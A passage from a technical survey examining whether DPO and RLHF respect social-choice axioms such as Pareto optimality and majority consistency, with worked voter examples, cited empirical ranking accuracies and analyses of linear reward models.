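The right-hand side does not contain α, so α changes how concentrated the policy is but not which of two responses is more likely. Soft Preference Learning can therefore fix collapse, and at α = 1 with a uniform reference model it reproduces a two-way vote exactly, but it does not correct any PO or PMC failure in the policy's ranking.

Whether collapse is a fault depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they trained on, and that much of this may be random error. If so, giving extra weight to the majority removes noise. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, a value of α between β and 1 worked best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes methods that don't rely on a single policy to represent disagreement. They train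 several reward models for different parts of the population, or a small set of them whose combined choices match the observed shares. They then sample from a mixture of policies or show users several answers.

Developers can also repeat training, using the trained policy as the next reference model. If the comparisons and β stay the same, each round adds another (r_i − r_j)/β to the log-odds, so n rounds are equivalent to one round with β/n. Starting from the uneven reference model in the table at β = 1, the first round gives the ranking C, A, B, which has the PO failure. The second gives A, B, C, which agrees with the majority, and the third gives B, A, C, which has the implicit reward's majority failure. Chen, He and colleagues analyze a more realistic version in which the policy also supplies new responses to compare. They prove that aggressive updates can make the policy oscillate forever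 when majority preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto very few responses when preferences are strongly ordered. They also identify settings that guarantee convergence.

### How trained policies rank pairs

The thresholds describe exact optima. To see what real models do, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured "ranking accuracy", the share of labeled pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the other. Most of the openly available models they tested, some trained with DPO and others with RLHF, scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets.

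They compared this with the accuracy that the same models would have at the exact optimum. The formula for the odds, together with the share of raters who preferred each response, gives this figure directly. Results on one dataset, AlpacaFarm, where those shares were available, were:

| model | accuracy, raw probabilities | accuracy, adjusted for length | optimum, raw (median over β) |
|---|---|---|---|
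| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

So at typical values of β the reference model would seldom reverse a majority preference in these pairs if training reached the optimum, but training doesn't reach it. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the reference model's wrong rankings when its held-out loss was lowest. Further training mostly led to overfitting. Their runs with GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B used the same dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

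One of their theorems shows why the loss can fall without changing the ranking. If the reference model favors the losing response by a log-ratio c, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). At the start of training, the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.69. In the five-voter case, with β = 1 and a reference model that makes C ten times as likely as B, the loss on the pair would have to fall to 0.095. At DPO's optimum it is 0.193, so the policy still favors C.

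Differences in length can make c very large. Suppose one response is 100 tokens longer than another and the reference model gives each extra token a probability of one half. The longer response is then 2^100 times less likely, and c is about 69. If these are the only two responses, the policy ranks the longer one higher at β = 0.1 only if more than 99.9 percent of voters prefer it, and at β = 0.01 only if more than two thirds do. These figures are illustrative and aren't taken from any of the papers. Since people often prefer longer responses, length probably also explains why the raw accuracies in the table are below 50 percent.

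This weakens the case for applying the axioms to the probabilities of individual texts. A good long answer can be worded in many ways, each extremely improbable, so a model can produce good long answers nearly all the time while giving any one of them less probability than a bad short one. The axioms make more sense for kinds of answers, such as the options of a multiple-choice question or the positions an essay could take. Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, adds another complication because developers often adjust the probabilities at each token to make the output more or less varied. Slocum and colleagues point out that this can change which of two whole responses is more probable.

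Ranking accuracy is also not the same as quality, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend using it to measure quality. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's responses rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while that rate fell.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. After they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO at β = 0.01, the policy ranked 55.9 percent of held-out pairs correctly. They also cite earlier work in which rankings by implicit reward and by probability agreed on only about half of the pairs after DPO training. So the choice of which to judge makes a large practical difference.

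Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to the weight that DPO gives each comparison. In their example, β is 1, the reference model favors the losing response by a log-ratio of 3, and the policy has reduced this to 1. The policy still makes the loser 2.7 times as likely as the winner, but the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. They call this "premature satisfaction". A better reference model helps only a little, since even one they had already trained on preferences favored the losing response in about 45 percent of pairs. When voters are divided, though, stopping short of reversing the order may not be a defect, because the policy may be at the optimum of the penalized objective.

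HyPO, a variant of DPO, ignores the reference model's log-ratio whenever it favors the losing response. With all other settings unchanged, accuracy rose to 60.4 percent, and in 55.9 percent of comparisons an automated judge preferred HyPO's responses to DPO's. A short calculation for two responses, i and j, which is not in the HyPO paper, shows how the change affects majorities. Suppose the reference model favors i by a log-ratio c, and a share Q of voters prefer j. DPO's policy puts j first only if Q exceeds σ(βc), which approaches 1 as c grows. HyPO's does so if Q exceeds 2σ(βc)/(1 + 2σ(βc)), which is always below two thirds, so a two-thirds majority always prevails, although the reference model can still block a narrow one.

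### Scoring the change in the odds

Between the implicit reward and the policy's raw probabilities lies another possible object of judgment, the direction in which training moves the odds. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define contextual preference accuracy (CPA) as the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model, with half credit if the odds have not changed. In symbols, the policy favors i over j if

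π(i)/π(j) > π_ref(i)/π_ref(j)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β turns this into the condition that i has the higher implicit reward. CPA is therefore the accuracy of the implicit reward's ranking, expressed as changes in the policy. When C starts out ten times as likely as B, training at β = 1 reduces the odds of C over B to about 2.1. CPA counts that pair as correct, although the policy still produces C more often.

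A predictor that sides with the majority on every pair has the highest possible CPA. When the majorities form a ranking, a policy reaches this maximum exactly when its changes in odds satisfy PMC. Wills and colleagues prove that every predictor with the lowest possible logistic loss, the loss that DPO uses, also has the highest possible CPA. Their theorem is about predictors that can choose a separate probability for each pair. DPO has to derive all its predictions from one score per response, and no such scores fit the five voters' preferences, so the theorem does not rule out DPO's majority failure.

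Their calibration inequality measures how much a higher loss can cost. Let P(f) be the CPA of a predictor f and L(f) its loss, and let P* and L* be the best possible values. Then

P* − P(f) ≤ √2 · √(L(f) − L*)

The proof starts with a single pair. If the true share is η and the predicted probability is q, siding with the wrong response lowers accuracy by at most 2|η − q|. The excess loss on the pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities, which is at least 2(η − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. Together these give the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it. Wills and colleagues describe this as a standard result about the logistic loss, and their contribution is to apply it to DPO.

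For the five voters, DPO's ranking B, A, C agrees with a randomly chosen voter on 66.7 percent of comparisons, and the majority ranking A, B, C on 73.3 percent. (These figures were also calculated for this example.) DPO's loss averages 0.560 per pair, against 0.449 for a predictor that treats each pair separately. The inequality therefore allows a shortfall of up to 47 percentage points, but the actual shortfall is under 7. It implies that CPA approaches its maximum as the excess loss approaches zero, but here no policy can have an excess loss below 0.111.

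Wills and colleagues trace this remainder to a quantity they call triangle-curl. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of i over j, j over k and k over i add up to zero, because the scores cancel. Triangle-curl is the average square of that sum over random triples of responses. Suppose that B beat C by ten to one instead of unanimously, with the other two majorities still at 60 percent. The sum would be log 1.5 + log 10 − log 1.5 ≈ 2.3, although the majorities contain no cycle. They prove that the smallest excess loss DPO can reach is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl plus a term for the limits of the network, and that a larger network can shrink only the second term. If the scores and the preferences stay away from certainty, the triangle-curl also gives a lower bound on the excess loss. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, a majority failure requires a nonzero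 triangle-curl, since DPO recovers the true scores if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A nonzero triangle-curl does not guarantee a majority failure, because badly fitting scores can still rank the responses in the majority order.

CPA, like any measure based on odds, cannot detect a shift of probability to responses outside the comparisons. Wills and colleagues note that both responses in a pair can lose probability even when their ratio moves in the right direction. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes this partly to the shape of the loss, which training can reduce by making the rejected response less likely without making the chosen one more likely. The probability then moves to responses outside the data, and the loss cannot prevent this for an unrestricted policy. If the policy divides the probability of every compared response by 1,000 and gives the rest to a text that no annotator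 has seen, all the odds between compared responses stay the same, and so does the loss. Whether the policy satisfies PO and PMC would not change either, because both are conditions on the order of compared responses.

### The same reference term in RLHF

None of this lets DPO avoid failures that RLHF can't. Given the same inputs, the two methods have the same exact optimum and therefore the same thresholds. Chen, Malladi and colleagues state their formula for both methods, while Xiao and colleagues derive preference collapse for RLHF alone. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) adds that, for both methods, the penalized optimum cannot give probability to responses that the base model rules out. The measured accuracies also support this. After adjustment for length, the two models in the table with DPO in their names scored 54 and 53 percent, as did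 Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose developers used RLHF.

DPO and RLHF appear to differ when one compares DPO's policy with RLHF's reward model. But both methods' policies contain the reference term, and neither method's scores do. After training, anyone with both the trained and reference models can still compute DPO's score, or implicit reward, for a given response as β·log(π/π_ref). If a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest implicit reward, the reference model affects which responses are sampled but not the choice among them. For the five voters, this procedure never picks C when B is available, but it always picks B over A.

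## The view that the failures seldom arise with real preference data

The five-voter example violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC) because B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The proofs show that such patterns exist, but not that they are common. Some researchers argue that real comparison data rarely produce this failure, either because annotators label each pair only once or because people's preferences are more orderly than those in the counterexamples. If they are right, the majority failure that DPO inherits is mainly a theoretical concern.

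### When each pair has one label

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models trained with RLHF work well even though reward learning violates nearly every majority axiom. Their explanation rests on how developers collect data. Most comparisons have only one label, because a second label for each would double the annotation cost. They therefore assume that each pair of distinct responses to a prompt has exactly one labeler. Different people may label different pairs, and even one person's labels may be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A).

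Every P_ij is then 0 or 1, and a response's win rate becomes a count of the opponents it beat. Suppose the labels form a ranking of n responses. The top response has n − 1 wins, the next has n − 2, and so on down to 0, so the Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the ranking and PMC holds. Xiao, Shi and colleagues also prove Condorcet consistency, which requires that a response that beats every other one by majority comes first. Such a response has n − 1 wins and nobody else can have more than n − 2. (A response that never loses has no finite best score, but treating each label as very slightly uncertain makes the scores finite and leaves this order intact.)

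Their theorem covers reward models, and its proof weights every pair equally, but a short argument that is not in their paper extends it to DPO's implicit reward and to unequal sampling. If the labels form a ranking, they match what a single voter with that ranking would produce. PMC for these labels is then equivalent to Pareto optimality (PO) for that voter, and DPO's weighted win rate satisfies PO under any independent sampling. The other axiom also holds, because a response c that beats all others has a weighted win rate of 1 − μ_c/2. Any rival j loses to c, so its rate is at most 1 − μ_c − μ_j/2, which is lower.

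But the "majority" in these theorems is a majority of one. The axiom that holds is about the labels, and the people who might have supplied them can have a different majority. For the five voters, suppose a randomly chosen voter labels each pair, independently of the other pairs. Four outcomes are possible (these figures, like the other worked examples in this section, come from direct calculation and not from the papers):

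| A against B | A against C | B against C | probability | wins of A, B, C | learned ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | 36% | 2, 1, 0 | A, B, C |
| B | A | B | 24% | 1, 2, 0 | B, A, C |
| A | C | B | 24% | 1, 1, 1 | three-way tie |
| B | C | B | 16% | 0, 2, 1 | B, C, A |

The learned ranking satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC) with respect to the labels in every row, since PMC requires nothing when the labels form a cycle. But the ranking matches the majority of the five voters only 36 percent of the time, and it puts B first more often than A.

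Single labels also lose a guarantee that the full preference matrix provided. In the third row B and C tie, although all five voters prefer B. Xiao, Shi and colleagues give the same cycle of three labels as their example of a PO failure, but regard it as harmless because no ranking could agree with all three labels. That defense works if the cycle is one person's real opinion, but not if every voter has a consistent ranking and the cycle arises by chance from who labeled which pair.

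With four responses, the order can reverse outright. Suppose half the voters rank i, k, x, y and the other half rank x, y, i, k. Everyone then puts i above k. With one random label per pair, there is a 1 in 16 chance that i loses to both x and y while k beats both, which gives k two wins and i one. With 98 other responses instead of two, each splitting the voters evenly against both i and k, the chance of a reversal rises above 40 percent. DPO at its exact optimum would make the same mistakes. These are sampling errors that more labels per pair would remove, but the assumption rules out more labels.

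In some public datasets each prompt has only two responses, so neither a cycle nor a PMC failure can occur. To show that larger sets matter, Xiao, Shi and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 description of its procedure, in which a labeler ranks four to nine responses to a prompt, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. They conclude that cycles can arise. But if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels cannot contain a cycle, and the fitted scores reproduce that person's ranking. If the labeler were drawn at random from the five voters, the fitted ranking would be A, B, C with probability 60 percent and B, C, A with probability 40 percent.

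More importantly, language models do not learn each prompt separately. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts that raise the same disagreement, and the model represents the three kinds of answer in the same way throughout. Even though each comparison has only one label, the loss is summed over all the prompts. Across them, the share of labels favoring one kind of answer over another comes close to the share among the five voters, so the shared scores that minimize the loss put B first. The model therefore still combines conflicting preferences, across prompts rather than within each one, and ranks the answers by win rate. This applies to both DPO and reward models, since both share parameters across prompts.

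So the theorem describes a model that memorizes its labels better than it describes one that generalizes from them. The link to RLHF's practical success is also a conjecture, because the paper does not test whether models trained on single labels respect majorities better. The paper calls the agreement with the axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of cost.

### Relabeling pairs by majority

If a developer can afford several labelers per pair, Xiao, Shi and colleagues propose to take a majority vote on each pair first and give the reward model only the winner. The loss becomes

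L(r) = −Σ_(i≠j) 1[P_ij > 1/2] log σ(r_i − r_j)

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Minimizing it ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, so they call the method Copeland RLHF. They prove that when every voter supplies a complete ranking, it satisfies PO, PMC, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency, which requires that a response ranked first by more than half of the voters comes first. Their proof of PO shows only that a unanimously worse response never has more wins than the better one, which leaves room for a tie. But the better response also beats the worse one itself, so it always has at least one win more.

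For the five voters, the method gives A two wins, B one and C none, which is the majority order. DPO could use the same fix, since only the labels change. If every pair has equal weight, the change of variables implies that DPO's implicit reward on the relabeled pairs ranks responses by Copeland score.

Relabeling requires more annotation, which Xiao, Shi and colleagues name as their main limitation. A small panel can also easily get a narrow majority wrong. If 60 percent of people prefer A to B, three random labelers side with that majority about 65 percent of the time, five about 68 percent and twenty-five about 85 percent. Relabeling also treats a 51 percent majority like a unanimous one, so it discards the margins that a policy would need to reflect a divided population.

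Xiao, Shi and colleagues also add axioms for the policy's probabilities, and standard RLHF violates one of them, group preference matching, even without relabeling. To satisfy this axiom, the voters are divided into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, and the policy must average the response probabilities that match each group, weighted by group size. For complete rankings, this comes close to giving each response the share of voters who rank it first. The five voters would get A 60 percent of the time, B 40 percent and C never, whereas probabilities proportional to exp(r) give 38, 51 and 11 percent.

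However, the axiom itself needs correcting, because the averaged distribution can depend on how the voters are divided into groups, contrary to what Xiao, Shi and colleagues claim. For example, two voters might rank three responses A, B, C and C, B, A. If each voter is a separate group, A and C get half each. If the two voters form a single group, they split evenly on every pair, so the fitted Bradley–Terry model has equal scores and gives each response a third.

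Ge and colleagues studied the majority-relabeled loss earlier for reward models whose scores are linear in features, where it repairs only one of the two axioms, PMC. They prove that, for essentially any nondecreasing loss, majority relabeling satisfies PMC whenever some linear score can produce the majority ranking. If weights θ order every pair as the majority does, multiplying θ by a large number brings the loss on every pair towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking has at least one pair in the wrong order, and the loss on that pair stays at or above its value at a tie.

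PO still fails. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule for linear scores that uses only the direction of each majority violates PO for some voters, so a better loss cannot prevent the failure. They construct majorities that form a ranking no linear score can produce. The rule must therefore output a different ranking, and for each ranking it might choose, there are voters with those same majorities who unanimously disagree with it on some pair. The rule cannot avoid contradicting them because it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous one.

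Leximax Copeland subject to PO satisfies both the Pareto and majority axioms by keeping a separate record of unanimous pairs. It considers only rankings that respect those pairs and that a linear score can express. Starting with first place, it fills each position with the remaining response that has the highest Copeland score among those that can go there. Each step requires solving small linear programs, and the rule needs only the majority directions and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample. However, the rule is a procedure for choosing a ranking and does not provide a loss that could replace DPO's.

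### Strongly transitive preferences

A different defense leaves the labeling alone and asks what shape people's preferences have. A preference matrix is strongly transitive if its majorities form a ranking and margins never shrink with distance along it. In symbols, whenever i ranks above j and j above k,

P_ik ≥ max(P_ij, P_jk)

The five voters violate this condition, since A ranks above B and B above C, but A beats C with only 60 percent of the votes while B beats C with 100 percent. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies the condition, but so do some preference matrices that no Bradley–Terry model fits. For example, the condition holds if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60 percent of the votes, but Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two shares would predict 69 percent for the third.

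Chen, He and colleagues prove that on strongly transitive preferences, IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO, keeps the majority order whatever distribution the compared responses come from. Their proof uses the fact that under strong transitivity, if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every opponent k. If k ranks below both, strong transitivity gives P_ik ≥ P_jk directly. If k ranks above both, it gives P_kj ≥ P_ki, which is equivalent. If k ranks between them, i wins or draws against k and j loses or draws. Averaging over any set of opponents therefore keeps the order.

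They state the theorem for IPO only, but nothing in this argument uses the squared loss. DPO's implicit reward also ranks responses by weighted win rate, so it keeps the majority order too. Counting only the matches that involve i and j themselves gives a lower bound on the difference:

W_i − W_j ≥ (μ_i + μ_j)(P_ij − 1/2)

which is positive for any strict majority. Chen, He and colleagues come close to this in their analysis of repeated DPO training. For a stricter form of strong transitivity, they show that the gap between neighboring implicit rewards is at least four times the gap in weighted win rate.

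The implicit reward of DPO or IPO respects the majority order under every sampling distribution exactly when the preference matrix is strongly transitive. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the sampling. If some response j does better against k than a higher-ranked i does, sampling k almost all the time makes W_j larger than W_i. For three responses sampled equally, with majority shares drawn uniformly between one half and one, two thirds of matrices are not strongly transitive, but only a quarter of those produce a PMC failure.

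How often are real preferences strongly transitive? The nearest thing to a count comes from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 responses with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Chen, He and colleagues took the prompts with at least four responses, picked four at random for each, and obtained 7,497 preference matrices:

| type of matrix | number | share |
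|---|---|---|
| strongly transitive | 4,924 | 66% |
| cyclic | 118 | 1.6% |
| neither | 2,455 | 33% |

The last row and the percentages follow by arithmetic. DPO's implicit reward cannot violate PMC on the strongly transitive matrices, and PMC requires nothing on the cyclic ones. Only the remaining third can produce a violation, and under equal sampling probably only some of them would. Strikingly few matrices contain a cycle, since 62.5 percent would if all six majorities among four responses were coin flips.

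However, the researchers computed these preferences from attribute scores rather than measuring what share of people preferred each response. For each pair of responses, they drew one of the five attributes at random and set P_ij = σ(s_i − s_j), where s is the response's score on that attribute. If they had used the same attribute for every pair in a matrix, the matrix would have followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and therefore been strongly transitive. All violations of strong transitivity come from switching attributes between pairs, and how many appear depends on how strongly the five scores are correlated. The strongly transitive matrix that Chen, He and colleagues print as an illustration fits a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, −1, 1 and 0.

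The construction may exaggerate disorder, because a person comparing two answers weighs several qualities at once and doesn't switch criterion at random from one pair to the next. It may also understate disorder, because a single score per attribute hides any disagreement among people about what counts as helpful. And it treats the more verbose answer as the winner whenever verbosity is the criterion, which many readers would dispute. The counts do show that conflicts between scored qualities in this dataset rarely produce cycles, but they don't measure how often a divided public would produce the five-voter pattern. Chen, He and colleagues did not claim that they do. They built the matrices as test cases for simulations of repeated training and left out the third that were neither cyclic nor strongly transitive.

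Testing directly whether majority preferences are strongly transitive would require several people to judge every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt. Disagreement rates on isolated pairs, such as the 37 percent that Slocum and colleagues note in their training data, measure only how often people differ. With four responses and 25 labelers per pair, one prompt takes 150 judgments. Even then, if 60 percent of people prefer one response in a pair, most of the labelers would prefer the other about 15 percent of the time.

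Xiao, Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which, with only three labelers, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. In large sets, a complete majority ranking may therefore seldom exist. DPO would then rarely violate PMC, but only because PMC would seldom apply. Condorcet consistency would still apply whenever one response beats all the others, and DPO can violate that axiom too, as it does for the five voters.

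### Average satisfaction in the worst case

A method that rarely breaks the axioms may still serve its users poorly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether alignment methods produce models that satisfy people on average. Each user has their own utilities and their own Bradley–Terry model, and prefers i to j with probability σ(κ(u_i − u_j)), where κ (β in the paper) sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

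When voters only name the option they prefer, high distortion is unavoidable. As *Distortion of AI Alignment* explains, a voter with a strong preference looks the same as one breaking a tie, and even randomized voting rules have a distortion of at least the order of √m with m options. Noisy choices carry more information, because people choose more consistently when their preference is strong. If everyone had the same utilities, enough comparisons would reveal them and distortion would fall to 1. This no longer works when users have different utilities.

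Gölz and colleagues prove that without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, RLHF and DPO both have a distortion of at least (1 − o(1))·κ, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as κ grows. With the penalty, distortion can grow exponentially in κ or be unbounded, depending on how the compared pairs are sampled. They also prove that another method can keep distortion to about κ/2 for any sampling of the pairs and any penalty strength. So part of the distortion comes from RLHF and DPO themselves, not from the data.

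A policy can satisfy the axioms and still give users less average utility than an alternative, as an example with two responses shows. Let κ be 5. Suppose 11 percent of users value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other 89 percent value A at 0.05 and B at 0. The minority nearly always chooses B and the rest choose A only 56 percent of the time, so A wins 50.1 percent of all comparisons. Without the penalty, RLHF and DPO always produce A. This agrees with the majority and violates no axiom, but the average utility is 0.045, compared with 0.11 for B.

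Majority relabeling makes things worse here. With the original labels, a uniform reference model and β = 1, DPO's policy would produce A and B about equally often, giving an average utility of 0.077. After relabeling, A wins every comparison and the policy moves towards producing only A. The relabeling that restores PMC thus also removes the evidence that a minority cares a great deal.

These bounds describe the worst case over all possible users, so they tell us no more about typical data than the counterexamples to PMC do. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, responds to the exponential bound with a finer analysis of RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned scores can be. DPO's loss puts no such limit on the implicit reward, so a defense of RLHF that depends on clipping does not automatically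 apply to DPO.

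## Whether the policy can express every ranking

The proof that DPO's implicit reward satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) uses one equation for each response, which sets its predicted wins equal to its actual wins. Those equations hold only for an unrestricted policy, which can change one response's probability relative to the reference model without changing the others. A language model computes every probability from the same parameters, so training on one pair of responses also changes the probabilities of other responses. If this effect is large enough, DPO can fail on unanimous preferences as well as on narrow majorities, and equal coverage of all pairs no longer prevents it.

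### How shared features reverse a unanimous preference

Suppose that scores are linear in the features, r_i = ⟨θ, x_i⟩. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero now gives

Σ_i x_i · (predicted wins of i − actual wins of i) = 0

This is one equation for each feature instead of one for each response. The model can predict too few wins for one response if it predicts too many for another with nearly the same features, because the two errors cancel.

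Ge and colleagues prove that linear scores can violate both the Pareto and majority axioms, using a pair of near-duplicate responses. The theorem covers any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing, as long as some score difference has a lower loss than a tie. The proof starts with three responses described by two features, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of voters ranks them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. If the majority is a suitable size, every best fit puts a positive weight on the first feature.

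Ge and colleagues then add a copy of each response. If the copies are identical to the originals, every comparison appears four times and each pair of an original and its own copy adds only a constant, so the best fit stays the same. They then shift the copies slightly, moving c', the copy of c, to (−ε, δε). This direction is supposed to please every voter but has a negative score under the fitted weights. A small shift barely changes the best fit, so for small enough ε the fit still ranks c' below c, even though every voter prefers c'. The majority ranking also puts c' above c, so pairwise majority consistency (PMC) fails on the same pair.

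The printed construction contains a small error. It requires δ to be less than 1 and gives the majority voters the direction (1, 1), but they then score c' at −(1 − δ)ε, which is below c. Giving these voters the direction (1, t) with t greater than 1/δ fixes the example. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) also mention in a footnote to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof uses an incorrect but correctable value.

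Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying a single response is enough, which allows an example with four responses. (The worked numbers here and in the rest of this section come from direct calculation, not from the papers.) Let c' = (−ε, 1.5ε), and take three voters, two with direction (1, 1) and one with direction (−1, 0). Each voter compares every pair. The last two columns hold the Bradley–Terry scores, with c fixed at 0 and ε very small:

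| response | features | score for two voters | score for the third voter | fitted, linear | fitted, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.876 | 1.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.521 | 1.14 |
| c' | (−ε, 1.5ε) | 0.5ε | ε | −0.108ε | 1.14 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters prefer c' to c. With unrestricted scores, c' leads c by 1.14, but the linear fit, with weights θ ≈ (0.355, 0.165), ranks c' below c. Counting a unanimous pair as one win, c' has 1.67 wins and c has 0.67, while the linear fit predicts 1.17 for each. Its predictions for a and b match their actual wins exactly.

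With two features, the scores of a, b and c determine the score of c', which is ε(4r_b − 2.5r_a). So c' scores higher than c only if b's score is more than 0.625 times a's. That ratio is 0.667 for the two voters who like a best. In the fit it is 0.594, because the third voter's opposition changes the spacing between a and b as well as shrinking their scores. The fit therefore does not rank c' above c.

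This failure is very small. When ε is below about 0.0086, the gap in score never exceeds about 0.0003. Above that value the failure disappears, because the comparison between c' and c has enough influence on the weights to put the two responses in the correct order. One might conclude that shared features cause trouble only between responses that are almost identical.

The near-duplicates in the proof make it easy to show that a failure exists, but they don't limit its size. Suppose we replace a with ten slightly different wordings of a, and b with ten of b, still comparing every pair equally often. We also move c' to (−0.5, 0.75), well away from c. All three voters still prefer c' to c, but there are 100 comparisons between versions of a and versions of b for every one between c' and c. The fitted weights are about (0.514, −0.042), so c' scores 0.29 below c. The model predicts that 57 percent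 of people prefer c, although nobody does.

A loss outside the theorem's conditions does not necessarily satisfy both PO and PMC. Ge and colleagues consider a rule that picks the linear score whose ranking disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. This rule satisfies PMC, but they show it can violate PO.

### Two kinds of restricted policy

Ge and colleagues' theorem concerns reward models. Whether it applies to DPO depends on which part of the policy is linear, as two short derivations show.

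In the first kind, training adds a linear term to the reference model's log-probabilities:

π(i) proportional to π_ref(i)·exp(⟨θ, x_i⟩/β)

Taking logarithms gives β·log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) = ⟨θ, x_i⟩ + a constant. The implicit reward is therefore linear in the features, and the DPO loss is exactly the loss that Ge and colleagues analyzed. All their counterexamples carry over, so DPO's implicit reward can violate PO even with equal coverage. The temperature β only rescales the weights. If the weights are stored as θ/β instead of θ, halving β doubles their optimal values and leaves the implicit reward unchanged.

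The policy's probabilities also depend on the reference model. In the example with ten wordings, if the reference model makes c and c' equally likely, then at β = 0.1 the trained policy produces c about 18 times as often as c', even though everyone prefers c'. If the reference model favored c' by more than 18 to one, the policy would produce c' more often and users wouldn't see the failure, but the implicit reward would still rank c above c'.

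In the second kind, the policy itself is linear in its log-probabilities and the reference model is something else:

π(i) proportional to exp(⟨w, x_i⟩)

The implicit reward is then β⟨w, x_i⟩ − β·log π_ref(i) plus a constant. Training can change only the first term. That term is almost the same for near-duplicates, so the reference model alone determines their order in the implicit reward. If the reference model makes c' twice as likely as c, then at β = 0.1 the implicit reward of c' is lower by 0.1·log 2 ≈ 0.069. The gap would be the same if all three voters had preferred c.

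Whether the policy violates PO along with the implicit reward depends on the rest of the reference model. If the reference model gives a, b and c equal probability and c' twice as much, the fitted policy makes c' less likely than c by under 1 percent, so both the policy and the implicit reward violate PO. If the reference model also makes b twice as likely as a and c, the fitted policy makes c' slightly more likely than c, so it respects the unanimous preference and only the implicit reward violates it. The policy cannot reproduce the reference model's two-to-one preference for c' over c in either case, because it cannot give near-duplicates very different probabilities.

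Ordinary DPO is closer to the first kind. Training starts from the reference model, so the policy class includes it, and the difference between the logits of two log-linear policies with the same features is also linear in those features. The second kind arises when developers use a separate reference model that the policy cannot imitate, such as a larger model.

A real language model fits neither kind exactly, even if developers freeze everything except the last layer. The model produces a text one token at a time, and each token's probability comes from dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary. The logarithm of that sum is not linear in the weights. Close to the reference model, one can still approximate the implicit reward by a linear function:

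β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ≈ β⟨w − w_ref, ∇ log π_ref(y)⟩

Here w and w_ref are the trained and original weights, and the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the probability of response y, serves as the features. The theorem then applies approximately if the policy stays close enough to the reference model. At β = 0.1, however, a score difference of 1 requires the ratio of two responses' probabilities to change by a factor of e^10. The change per token is small in a text of several hundred tokens but large in a short answer, where the approximation may not hold.

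### What more expressive scores change

Hollender and Kraiczy use an example with only one voter to explain why a model with limited capacity would give up a preference that everybody shares. The paper's version uses symbols, and the numbers here are one instance. The voter has the direction (0.5, 1), and the responses are X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is X, Z, Y. With no limit on the weights, a linear score can copy this ranking and drive the loss toward zero by making the weights ever larger.

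If the weights must have length 1, the best weights are about (0.998, 0.055), which puts Z 0.09 below Y, although the only voter prefers Z. X is far from both Y and Z in feature space, while Y and Z are close together. Turning the weights toward X therefore lowers the loss on both comparisons that involve X, but turning them away to rank Z above Y lowers the loss on that pair only slightly.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a budget. With several voters, disagreement keeps the weights small without an imposed limit, because if some voters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a very large score difference in either direction gives a high loss.

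With a budget, β also limits the implicit reward, which it doesn't do otherwise. Developers often train with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In the first kind of policy, the stored weights are θ/β, so limiting their length to B limits the length of θ to β·B. A smaller β therefore tightens the budget for the implicit reward. This follows from the formula, but none of these papers tests it.

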